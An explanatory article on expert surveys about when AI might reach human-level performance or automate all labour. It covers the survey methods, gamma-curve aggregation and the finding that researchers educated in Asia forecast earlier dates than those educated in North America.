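# Expert surveys on whether and when AI will transform society, and how forecasts differ by region

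## What experts are asked, and how their answers become a forecast

For more than fifty years, researchers have asked experts when machines will match people. In 1972 Donald Michie polled participants in a lecture series at University College London, and most thought that something like human-level artificial intelligence (AI) would take at least fifty years, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019). Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 surveys on the question in *Forecasting AI Progress*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey its authors knew of, which 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues answered in October 2023.

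These surveys use expert elicitation, in which a team follows a set procedure to collect judgements, usually probabilities or dates, from people with relevant knowledge. The respondents know AI but have no special training in forecasting, and Grace and colleagues warn readers not to treat the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. Since 2016, surveys have repeatedly found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect human-level AI sooner than those who took theirs in North America. The meaning of this difference depends on what event the respondents thought they were dating and how the survey teams turned a few numbers per person into a forecast.

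### Whether, when, and for better or worse

A societal discontinuity is a change in how society works that is large and fast enough to break with earlier trends. Electrification remade factories and homes, but it doesn't qualify because it took decades, which gave people time to adjust.

No published survey of experts appears to use the phrase "transform society" in a question. *When Will AI Transform Society?*, a 2025 study, surveyed members of the Swedish public and asked about separate developments, such as medical breakthroughs and machines that can do every type of job as well as humans. A canvassing of technology experts by the Pew Research Center and Elon University comes closer. It asked whether significant social and civic innovation was likely by 2030, and about 84% of the 666 people who answered said yes. But "significant innovation" could cover anything from a better petition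 website to a new form of government, so we can infer little from the 84% about how many expected society to be transformed.

Whether AI will transform society, when it will, and whether people will welcome the change are separate questions. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call the first "analytically prior" to the question of benefit or harm, and complain that the argument about human extinction keeps drawing attention away from it. They divide the disputants into transformationalists, who think that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks) will change society profoundly, and skeptics, who doubt it. In their view, the two camps disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run. Knowing how to train a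 neural network doesn't answer these questions. If Fisher and Severini are right, a survey of machine-learning researchers partly measures the respondents' views on the philosophy of history, although the survey team chose them for other reasons. Fisher and Severini grant that some disputes are technical, such as whether current methods will keep improving as they are scaled up. The philosophical disagreements also matter more for a forecast about 2100 than for one about next year.

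The main surveys have no separate question about whether AI will transform society. Respondents give dates or probabilities for an event, and those who think it will never happen have to say so in answer to a question about timing. Whether the outcome will be good or bad is a separate question. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues told participants to assume that very advanced AI will exist at some point, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Participants were given the same assumption whether they expected the technology in 2035 or 2200, so the date someone gives is not a sign of enthusiasm or worry.

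### A technical breakthrough without a social break, and the reverse

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that society could break with its past before the technology reaches a threshold such as artificial general intelligence. He calls that threshold the "technological singularity". By "social singularity" he means a discontinuity in society that people bring about because they expect the threshold.

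The same mechanism drives a bank run. Customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails regardless of its finances. Similarly, people who think machines are about to overtake them may organise to stop the technology, while others organise to speed it up, and governments and firms begin to act as if the outcome were certain. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" only for the point at which these reactions grow strong enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI, so protest or slow regulation does not yet qualify. The reaction may then halt AI before it reaches the technological threshold, making the prediction self-defeating, or AI may reach the threshold anyway.

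Jedlička's argument is conceptual. He supports it with historical analogies, such as the Luddite machine-breaking of 1811–1812, and describes them as aids to thought. He doesn't define how strong a reaction must be to count, and he says its timing is hard to predict, so researchers couldn't put the concept into a questionnaire as it stands. Still, the sequence he describes is coherent, and it shows that Grace and colleagues' main question on timing excludes one of the main routes to a societal discontinuity. They asked participants to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption," so a researcher who expects a political revolt to shut down AI laboratories in the 2030s has to put that belief aside before answering.

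The break can also come late, or not at all. Printers in Europe had movable type for more than half a century before the Reformation made mass use of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, accordingly separate technical capability from deployment, and deployment from the transformation of society. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement about dates to forecasters who have different ones of these in mind. (Language models drafted most of their text, with human researchers directing, checking and revising it.)

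### The stand-ins

The surveys include no direct question about a discontinuity, so any answer has to be inferred from a proxy. The most common is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They deliberately made this stricter than an earlier definition, which required only that a machine carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The 2023 version adds that respondents should ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and should "think feasibility, not adoption."

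In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked most of their respondents about a weaker "human-level" definition. It requires that machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and it drops the condition about cost. Other things being equal, a weaker definition should produce an earlier date, which matters when comparing years across surveys.

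HLMI could arrive well before or well after a societal discontinuity. Machines might become able to do every task while firms, laws and habits delay their use for a generation. Or society might change abruptly when machines can do 60% of tasks, long before they can do them all.

Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, participants answered this question only after estimating when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and naming an occupation they expected to be among the last. Respondents put FAOL many decades later than HLMI, although the two definitions look almost equivalent. The 2023 wording says "could be built" and repeats the instruction to think about feasibility, so Sarma and colleagues misread at least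 that version when they say that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. Like HLMI, FAOL leaves out adoption, and it also leaves out wages, ownership, and what people would do with their days.

Both definitions set the bar at or near the top. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried a ladder instead. They defined transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work, and then kept the term out of the questionnaire altogether. In the summer of 2018 they approached people at three AI conferences, two in Stockholm and one in Prague, and received 164 complete responses. The questions concerned "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do, and when AI could feasibly do 50%, 90% or 99% of them at the level of a typical human. For the two higher shares they asked twice: once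 about narrow systems, each built for its own task or class of tasks, and once about a broad system, a single algorithm that handles a wide variety. The median answers, in years from 2018, were these:

| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks, broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
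| 99% of tasks, narrow systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of tasks, broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

These numbers predate today's language models and are of historical interest as forecasts, but they still show how much definitions matter. In the same sitting, the same respondents gave even odds to AI reaching the lowest threshold by 2028 and the highest by 2068. The survey does not identify which threshold would disrupt society. Its definition also refers to AI "replacing" humans, while respondents estimated only what AI could feasibly do.

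An intelligence explosion is closer to a break with trend than HLMI or FAOL, because the question about it includes speed. Grace and colleagues gave participants the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could, in less than five years, make technological progress more than ten times as fast. Participants then chose one of five probability bands to show how likely they thought the argument was to be broadly correct. But the argument covers only the speed of technological progress, and the main question has no date because it concerns what would follow once AI does the research.

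Finally, a survey team can ask experts to rate AI's impact on a scale. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in 2025, uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which grades technologies by their effect on society. Unlike the earlier questions, this one is directly about society. However, the rating measures how much a technology changes society, not how fast, so a slow revolution and a sudden one can get the same rating.

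### From three answers to a curve

Survey teams calculate most of the headline years in this field, such as 2047 in "a 50% chance by 2047", from experts' answers, and no expert may have given that exact year. The method has changed little since 2016.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a probability and a year, using one of two question forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the probability of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, the team names three horizons and respondents estimate the probability that the event will have happened by each. For HLMI in 2023, the horizons were 10, 20 and 40 years. The paper on the 2016 survey gives 10, 25 and 50 years, but Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that survey, give 10, 20 and 40 for it. In 2023, a random half of the participants received each form and kept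 it throughout. Not everyone saw every question, so that year's HLMI forecast is based on answers from 1,714 people and the FAOL forecast on answers from only 774.

The team then removes contradictory answers. Some participants give an event a 60% chance of happening within 10 years but a 30% chance within 20, which is impossible because the second period includes the first. In 2023 the team discarded such answers from about 200 participants.

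What happens next is easiest to follow with one person. Imagine a respondent in October 2023 who gets the fixed-years form. She gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 25% within 20 years and 60% within 40. She has not said when she thinks the odds become even. To find out, the team draws a smooth curve as near as possible to her three points, and takes the curve from the gamma family. Every gamma curve starts at zero, rises, and flattens out towards 100%. Two numbers fix it: a shape *k*, which governs how long the curve stays low before it climbs, and a scale *θ*, which stretches it along the time axis. The probability that the event has happened *t* years from now is

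F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 1. A computer tries values of *k* and *θ* until the sum of the squared misses,

(F(10) − 0.10)² + (F(20) − 0.25)² + (F(40) − 0.60)²,

is as small as it can get.

The best fit for this respondent has a shape of about 2.05 and a scale of about 19.4 years. Rounding these to 2 and 20 hardly changes the curve and gives a formula that a reader can check on a calculator: F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/20)e^(−t/20). It gives 9.0% at 10 years, 26.4% at 20 and 59.4% at 40, compared with her answers of 10%, 25% and 60%. The curve crosses 50% at 33.6 years, so her median year is 2057.

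The same curve reaches 10% after about 11 years and 90% after about 78. If she had received the fixed-probabilities form and been perfectly consistent, she would have written 11, 34 and 78. Real respondents are not consistent in this way, and the fixed-years form has tended to produce later dates.

The 78 is doubtful because our respondent gave no answer for any year after the fortieth, and the curve beyond that point comes from the choice of a gamma distribution. Suppose she privately thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never do every task. Her own curve would level off at 70%, but the fitted curve passes 70% in year 49 and keeps rising because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a gamma curve assumes that the probability eventually reaches 100%. The fit therefore treats her doubt about whether machines will ever do every task as a belief about when they will.

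Survey teams have handled answers of "never" in different ways. In 2023, Grace and colleagues recorded them as 100,000,000 years and reported that the exact size of the number made no difference. In 2022, the same team had used the largest year given by any other respondent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Of their 164 respondents, 15 gave at least one such answer, and the team seems to have left those answers out of the fitted curves. Leaving them out makes a forecast earlier, because it then reflects only people who expect the event to happen.

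Finally, the team combines the individual curves into one pooled forecast, most simply by averaging their probabilities for each year. "50% by 2047" then means that the average probability across respondents reaches 50% in that year. It does not mean that half of them expect HLMI by 2047, or that any one of them gives it a 50% chance by then. The shaded band that papers draw around such a curve shows how precisely the average is estimated. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because their views had converged.

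### What "region" can mean

A researcher with a first degree from Beijing who now lives in Zurich, works there for an American company and holds a Canadian passport could count as Asian, European or North American, depending on the survey.

A researcher who took her undergraduate degree in Asia and now lives in Europe and works there for a North American company could be counted in any of the three regions, depending on how a survey sorts its respondents. Grace and colleagues would have counted her in Asia in 2016, because they used the region of a person's undergraduate institution as a proxy for country of origin. They noted that many of their Asian respondents were by then studying or working elsewhere. Later surveys in the series kept the rule. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sorted by continent of current residence and would have counted her in Europe. Their questionnaire asked for name,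 employer and job title but not country, so they presumably had to work out where people lived, and they listed some as "undetermined". Sorting by employer would put her in North America if the region is that of the company's headquarters, and in Europe if it is that of her office. Surveys of policy experts often go by nationality. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2034*, a poll of strategists and foresight practitioners, describes its 288 respondents as mostly US citizens.

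The best way to group researchers by region depends on what shapes their expectations of AI. If schooling or upbringing does, the place of their first degree should show the effect more clearly than their current residence, since so many researchers move. Residence is the better measure if colleagues and local news matter more. A survey that groups researchers by residence and finds no regional gap would therefore not contradict one that groups them by first degree and finds a large gap.

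A single paper can use more than one meaning of region. To check who had declined to take part in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that people "in Asia" responded at 84% of the base rate. That wording seems to describe where people were at the time. The paper's regional forecasts instead group respondents by where they took their first degree, so the check does not show whether researchers educated in Asia were more or less likely to respond than others.

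## The 2016 survey that found a gap between Asia and North America

Grace and colleagues found the regional gap in a survey they ran in May and June 2016. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. They did not reveal the subject in the invitation email, because doing so might have made people with strong opinions about AI more likely to respond than others. They offered $250 to every tenth person who finished the survey, which took about twelve minutes. Each participant saw a random selection of questions about when AI would reach human level, when it would be able to do 32 narrower tasks such as folding laundry, and how much good or harm it might do.

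Participants read more than the one-sentence definition of HLMI in the published paper. The full questionnaire is reproduced in *2016 ESPAI questions printout* from AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey with academic partners. It also told participants to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage and to think about feasibility rather than adoption, so these instructions were not new in 2023. The printout also settles the conflict over the fixed-years form, which asked for the probability of HLMI 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The team had meant to ask about 50 years, and the 40 was a typing error, according to AI Impacts' results page, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

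The pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, within 9 years, and a 50% chance by 2061, within 45 years. The typical respondent thought HLMI less likely in the near term. On the fixed-probabilities form, the median answers were 15 years for a 10% chance, 40 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. On the fixed-years form, the median probabilities were 1% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 40. The pooled curve reaches 10% earlier than either set of medians because it is an average, which a few confident people can pull up. If nine people give an event a 1% chance within ten years and a tenth person gives it 90%, the average is almost 10%.

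The pooled forecast gave full automation of labour a 50% chance within 122 years. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation cannot come later than HLMI, yet its 50% date was 77 years later. The blogger Peter (2017), in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, reasonably called the results "bizarre" for this reason.

Surveying different experts changed the forecasts much less than changing the question did. In 2017 Toby Walsh put an almost identical question about HLMI to roboticists and other AI experts. The median date for a 50% chance was 2065 among the roboticists and 2061 among the other AI experts, compared with 2057 among the machine-learning researchers. Grace and colleagues describe this difference as tiny beside the one they found between regions.

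### Thirty years and seventy-four years

The questionnaire did not ask respondents where they came from or had studied, so Grace and colleagues used academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar to look up where each person had taken their first degree. They could not find this for about 8% of respondents.

They then computed a separate pooled forecast for each region. The forecast for the 68 people who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, by 2046. For the 64 who took theirs in North America, it was 74 years, by 2090. The European group had 58 people, and another 21 studied elsewhere, including the Middle East. The groups total 211 people rather than 352, partly because not everyone received the question about HLMI.

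The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents. The median was 28 years for the 36 people who had studied in China and 76 years for the 53 who had studied in the United States. Another 20 had studied in India, so China and India account for 56 of the 68 people in the Asian group. The result is therefore very weak evidence about researchers from Japan, South Korea or Singapore.

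Grace and colleagues also broke down the answers about jobs by region. The figures are the years from 2016 until the pooled forecast reaches 50%:

| Event | Asia | Europe | North America | North America minus Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | not given | 74 | 44 |
| Full automation of labour | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 64.4 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 |
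| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.2 |
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 |

The Asian group gave an earlier date than the North American group in every row, as the authors point out. For truck drivers, though, the gap is about five months, which is too small to be meaningful in a survey of this size. The European group expected truck drivers and surgeons to be automated later than the other two groups did, and AI researchers much earlier.

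Two figures in the Asian column contradict each other. They put the automation of AI researchers 109 years away, but the automation of all occupations, including AI researchers, 104 years away. The same people answered both questions, so either some of them contradicted themselves or the curve-fitting introduced the error. In either case, differences of a few years between dates a century away are not meaningful.

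The 2018 journal version is the better source for these figures. Grace and colleagues' 2017 preprint has the wrong labels on three rows, so truck driving appears to be 31 to 46 years from automation, even though the forecast in its abstract was that AI would drive trucks by 2027.

### The statistical test

With 68 people in one group and 64 in the other, a gap could arise by chance. To test this, Grace and colleagues took the logarithm of the number of years until each respondent's curve reached 50% and regressed it on region, gender, citations, seniority and question form. They used a robust method, which keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the result.

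The regression compares each region with Asia. The coefficient for North America is 1.05, with a standard error of 0.21. The outcome is a logarithm, so this coefficient corresponds to a ratio of e^1.05, or about 2.9. A respondent who had studied in North America typically put HLMI almost three times as far away as an otherwise similar respondent who had studied in Asia. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.9 to 4.3. The *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if region made no difference, rounds to zero at five decimal places.

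The coefficient for Europe is 0.52, which means the European group put HLMI about 1.7 times as far away as the Asian group did, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.6 and a *p*-value of 0.016. The European forecasts for HLMI therefore fall between the Asian and North American ones. The estimates for the Middle East and the remaining regions are slightly earlier than for Asia, but they come from so few people that there could be no difference, or a fairly large one in either direction. Still, they are a reason not to assume that Asia is the unusual region, since the unusual group may be people who had studied in North America.

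Neither citations nor seniority, measured as years since starting a PhD, predicted the answers (*p* = 0.45 and 0.47). The team did not test age itself. Gender did not predict the answers, but only about 5% of respondents were women, so the survey could hardly have detected a difference. Besides region, only the form of the question had a clear effect. People who received the fixed-probabilities form gave dates about 29% closer than those who received the fixed-years form, a much smaller effect than that of region.

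Region could also have affected who answered the survey. Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not responded. They do not explain why they report 352 respondents elsewhere. Unlike in the 2023 check, they sorted both groups by the region where people earned their first degree. People who had studied in Asia made up 30.5% of respondents and 34.3% of non-respondents, while the shares for North America were 25.4% and 22.1%. Chance could easily produce differences of that size.

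Respondents had fewer citations on average than non-respondents (about 2,740 against 4,530) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). The paper calls these differences small, which seems an understatement, but neither trait predicted the dates people gave, so the differences probably had little effect on the results. The comparison cannot rule out that people's forecasts affected whether they responded, because the non-respondents' forecasts are unknown. People who expected HLMI soon may have been more likely to respond if they had studied in Asia, and less likely if they had studied in North America.

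### From "studied in Asia" to "Asian"

*Some survey results!* (Grace 2017), by the survey's lead author, gives the most exact short description of the result. It refers to "researchers who studied in Asia" and explains that the 30 and 74 years came from something that is "basically a mean". The survey paper is less exact, with "Asian respondents" and "North Americans" in its abstract and a heading that reads "Asians Expect HLMI 44 Years Before North Americans". The paper explains at the end of the section under that heading that these labels refer to undergraduate institutions, and that many of the Asian respondents had since left Asia.

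Popular accounts mostly followed the abstract. Future Timeline (2017) reported that "Asian respondents predict these dates much sooner than North Americans" and added, correctly, that seniority made no difference. RealKM, in a series on the top 100 journal articles of 2017, gave the regional finding in almost the same words as the abstract. Some of the "Asian respondents" may well have been in California, but a reader of either summary would naturally think the survey compared researchers working in Asia with researchers working in North America.

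News coverage distorted the dates more. Digital Journal's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything* mentioned the 50% chance but then listed the separate milestones as plain predictions, including one that robots will perform most surgery by 2053. Respondents had estimated when machines could do a surgeon's work better and more cheaply, with explicit instructions to disregard adoption. They gave a 50% chance that this would be feasible by 2053, which is different from predicting that hospitals would use robots for most surgery by then.

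The survey found that Asian respondents expected HLMI sooner, but it offers no evidence that researchers in Asia know something others do not, for example about work in Chinese laboratories. It recorded respondents' expectations at a time when nobody could check whether they were right, and it collected no information on what respondents had seen or where in the world they worked. Citations, the closest thing in the data to a measure of expertise, did not predict the answers. The survey also could not determine whether the gap reflects schooling, culture, the selection of people who emigrate or something else.

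### What two medians can hide

Predictions differed among the 352 experts Grace surveyed, and also within the groups of 68 and 64, although Alexander later joked in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the AI revolution had surprised everyone except those 352 experts.

The size of the gap, 44 years, is also less certain than its existence. About half the participants received the fixed-years form, which stopped at 40 years. The Asian group's 30 years falls within that range, but for many people in the North American group the 50% point fell far outside it, where the estimate depends on the gamma curve and small changes in an answer have large effects. For example, suppose the imaginary respondent from earlier, whose gamma curve has a shape of 2, lowers her probability of HLMI within 40 years by ten points. If she lowers it from 70% to 60%, her 50% date moves from about 28 years away to 33, but if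 she lowers it from 35% to 25%, the date moves from about 54 years away to 70. It is therefore safer to say that the North American group put HLMI two to three times as far away as the Asian group did than to say that it expected HLMI 44 years later.

Nor do the medians reveal how much people within a region disagreed. Grace and colleagues mention large variation between individuals but print no figure for the spread inside each group. We can estimate it from the regression. When two groups have the same spread *s*, the standard error of the difference between their averages is roughly

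s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

With a standard error of 0.208 and groups of 68 and 64, *s* is about 1.2. The European figures give the same value. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the regression used the same people as the regional forecasts and that the logarithms of their answers follow a bell curve.

Converted to years, a spread of 1.2 is a factor of about 3.3 in either direction. If we centre each group on its published median, around two-thirds of the people who had studied in Asia would give a date between 9 and 100 years away, and around two-thirds of those who had studied in North America would give one between 22 and 246 years away. The ranges overlap from 22 to 100 years, which covers most of the Asian group's range and about a third of the North American group's. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had studied in North America would give the earlier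 date about 30% of the time.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference between the groups, and the difference is large enough to matter to anyone who combines the answers. But a respondent's region is a weak guide to their individual view, because two people from the same region would typically differ by a factor of about three, which is as much as the typical difference between the regions. The respondents seem not to have realised how far apart they were. According to Grace, more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

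## The repeated surveys of 2019 to 2024

The 2016 survey's forecasts of 30 and 74 years came from only 132 people, who had all published at the same two conferences in the same year. Four later surveys drew larger or newer samples. Zhang and colleagues ran one in 2019, and AI Impacts ran the others in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Almost all the questions in the 2023 survey are identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so those three years are easy to compare. Comparing the 2019 survey with them takes more care because Zhang and colleagues changed both the definition and the arithmetic.

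### A stable forecast in 2019

Zhang and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS (the new name for NIPS), and 524 of them (20%) responded. A technical error had left some questions out of part of the survey, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. After dropping people who skipped the forecasting questions or gave contradictory answers, they had 289 people's forecasts of when human-level machine intelligence would arrive.

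The pooled forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2060. The team calculated this year by taking the median shape and median scale of the individual gamma curves and drawing a single curve from them. Extreme answers have less influence on this method than on averaging everyone's probabilities, as Grace and colleagues did in 2016. Applied to the 2016 answers, the new method gives 2058 instead of 2061. The forecast therefore hardly moved in three years, although the 2019 respondents were forecasting a less demanding achievement and might have been expected to give an earlier year.

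Zhang and colleagues also went back to the 352 people from 2016 and asked them the HLMI question in its original wording. They could match the answers of 49 people across the two surveys, few of whom had studied in Asia. Their forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could be due to chance.

Researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave earlier forecasts than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 narrower milestones. They expected an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. People who expected the milestones early were not noticeably more likely to expect human-level machines early (*p* = 0.70 or 0.79, depending on the statistical model). Respondents don't seem to base their dates for such machines on their forecasts for particular tasks.

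Zhang and colleagues could check a few of the 2016 milestone forecasts. Those forecasts implied that about four milestones would be reached by January 2022, with a plausible range of one to seven. Two were reached. One of them, outperforming professional testers on all Atari games, was reached in 2020, although the 2016 forecast gave it only a 50% chance of being reached by late 2033. Two events are too few to show whether researchers generally predict milestones too late or too early, and the check covers only the period before ChatGPT's release.

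### What "49% shorter" means

In their 2022 paper on the survey, Zhang and colleagues say that people who took their first degree in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than people who took theirs in North America, but the coefficients in their regression table imply a smaller difference.

As in 2016, the regression predicts the logarithm of the number of years until a respondent's curve reaches 50%. With only region, gender and years since the first degree as predictors, the coefficient for Asia is −0.472. Assuming the logarithms are natural, which fits the size of the other numbers in the table, the ratio is e^−0.472, or 0.62, so timelines were about 38% shorter. The 49% figure seems to come from reading the coefficient in a different regression, −0.495, directly as a percentage. If a respondent who had studied in North America expected human-level machines in 60 years, a similar respondent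 who had studied in Asia would expect them in about 37 years, rather than the 31 years that a 49% reduction would give.

A second sentence in the paper is more misleading, because readers would naturally conclude from it that the regional gap disappeared once Zhang and colleagues accounted for the question's wording. They ran a fuller regression that added citations, workplace, conference, familiarity with AI safety, views on whether the outcome would be good, and the form of the question. They write that only the form of the question significantly predicted the answers.

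The coefficient for Asia went from −0.472 to −0.495, so the estimated gap grew slightly, and it remains significant at the 5% level in the table. This contradicts the text. Question form was also unlikely to explain the gap, because the team assigned it at random and people from both regions should have received each form about equally often.

A better reason for caution is that none of the significant results would remain significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing these results to mention. The full regression has sixteen predictors. If none of them had a real effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the 5% test is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. Holm's correction guards against this by requiring the smallest of the sixteen *p*-values to be below 0.05/16, or about 0.003. The coefficient for Asia is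 2.15 standard errors from zero, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.03. Even the *p*-value for question form, about 0.004, is slightly above the threshold.

The correction is meant for searching many results for any that stand out. But the difference between Asia and North America had already been a headline result in 2016, so someone checking only that result in the 2019 data would have run one test and found a significant difference. It is reasonable to treat 2019 as a weak replication, since the direction is the same but the 95% interval implied by the standard error runs from 2% to 60% shorter.

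The gap may also have narrowed. In 2016, people who had studied in North America put HLMI 2.9 times as far away as those who had studied in Asia, and in 2019 the ratio was 1.6. This change could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.06). People who had studied in Europe again fell in between, although in 2019 their forecasts did not differ significantly from those of either other group.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate an error of up to 20% when the country of a person's first degree is used to infer nationality. Such errors usually make differences between groups look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain the gap.

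### The drop between 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022. It contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the previous year, and 738 (17%) responded. In October 2023 the team widened the survey to six venues and found 18,459 working email addresses. A pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate, so the team offered everyone $50, and 15% responded.

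The invitations described the subject only as the future of AI progress, but they linked to earlier surveys, so recipients who followed the links could learn more in advance than in 2016. Grace and colleagues therefore asked how much people had thought about the subject before. Only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts and alarmists probably did not dominate the sample, but most of the forecasts came from people who had not thought very hard about the question.

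Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the year in which the pooled forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060. In a survey fourteen months later, it was 2047. The year for a 10% chance moved less over those fourteen months, from 2029 to 2027, and was still later than in the 2016 survey, when it was 2025.

Grace and colleagues checked whether the new venues had caused the drop and found that they had not. The 2023 forecast from people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed from that of the other participants by about three months. The team also tested the change among people who had received the fixed-probabilities form, using an average that excludes the most extreme answers. This average fell by 12.5 years, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

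The reasons for the shift are less clear. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters warned about AI, but respondents were not asked why they chose their dates. They mainly revised their forecasts for the most distant developments, for which they had the least evidence. Their expectations about specific tasks moved far less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date came forward by one year on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later.

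### The regional gap in 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues report that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who took theirs in North America. An appendix charts the 2023 forecasts by region, covering 624 people with first degrees from Asia, 499 from Europe, 414 from North America and 72 from elsewhere. The paper gives no regional figures for 2022, and no median or test statistic for any single region in 2023.

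It gives the size of the regional difference only in a different appendix, in a passage on who responded. People who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents as a group.

The 2023 gap is about a quarter of the 44-year gap from 2016, but the two are not directly comparable. The 2016 figure compares Asia with North America, where people gave the latest dates. The 2023 figure compares Asia with a mixture that includes Europe, whose forecasts had been closer to Asia's. Everyone's timelines had also become shorter. If every respondent halves the number of years until HLMI, the gap in years halves too, even though the proportional difference between the groups stays the same.

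The pooled forecast for everyone was 24 years, and the Asian group made up 39% of the people whose region is known. If the 11-year gap is between pooled forecasts, and these combine roughly like averages, the Asian group's forecast was about 17 years and the others' about 28. The ratio is roughly 1.6, the same as in 2019, but the agreement means little because the comparison groups differ.

The claim that the 2023 gap is statistically significant is plausible even without seeing the test. If individual answers varied as much as in 2016, a difference of only 16% would be significant at the 5% level with groups of 624 and 414. In a sample this large, a significant result shows that a gap exists, but is very weak evidence of whether it is big enough to matter.

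The changing regional mix of respondents doesn't explain why the pooled forecast moved earlier. The Asian group's share rose from 32% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. With an 11-year gap between the regional forecasts, that increase of seven percentage points would bring the pooled date forward by less than a year.

In a much larger sample than in 2016, region again predicted the dates respondents gave, while citations and time in the field, both rough measures of expertise, had no significant effect.

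### December 2024

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in its series in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures here come from a report by Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, not from the survey paper itself. The team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it had 1,580 responses.

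Portfolio gives no breakdown by region, so the evidence for the gap in this series ends with 2023.

The pooled forecast for HLMI moved another five years closer, to 2042. The table shows the year in which each survey's forecast reached 50%:

| Survey | People | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
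| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Two entries differ between sources. Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey's HLMI forecast, probably because of rounding, since Grace and colleagues also describe that forecast as 37 years from 2022. For the 2016 survey's full automation forecast, their paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys gives 2136 in the text but 2138 in an appendix table. The table is more likely to be right because it matches the 122 years in the original paper. The 2019 survey is missing here because its 2060 forecast refers to the weaker definition.

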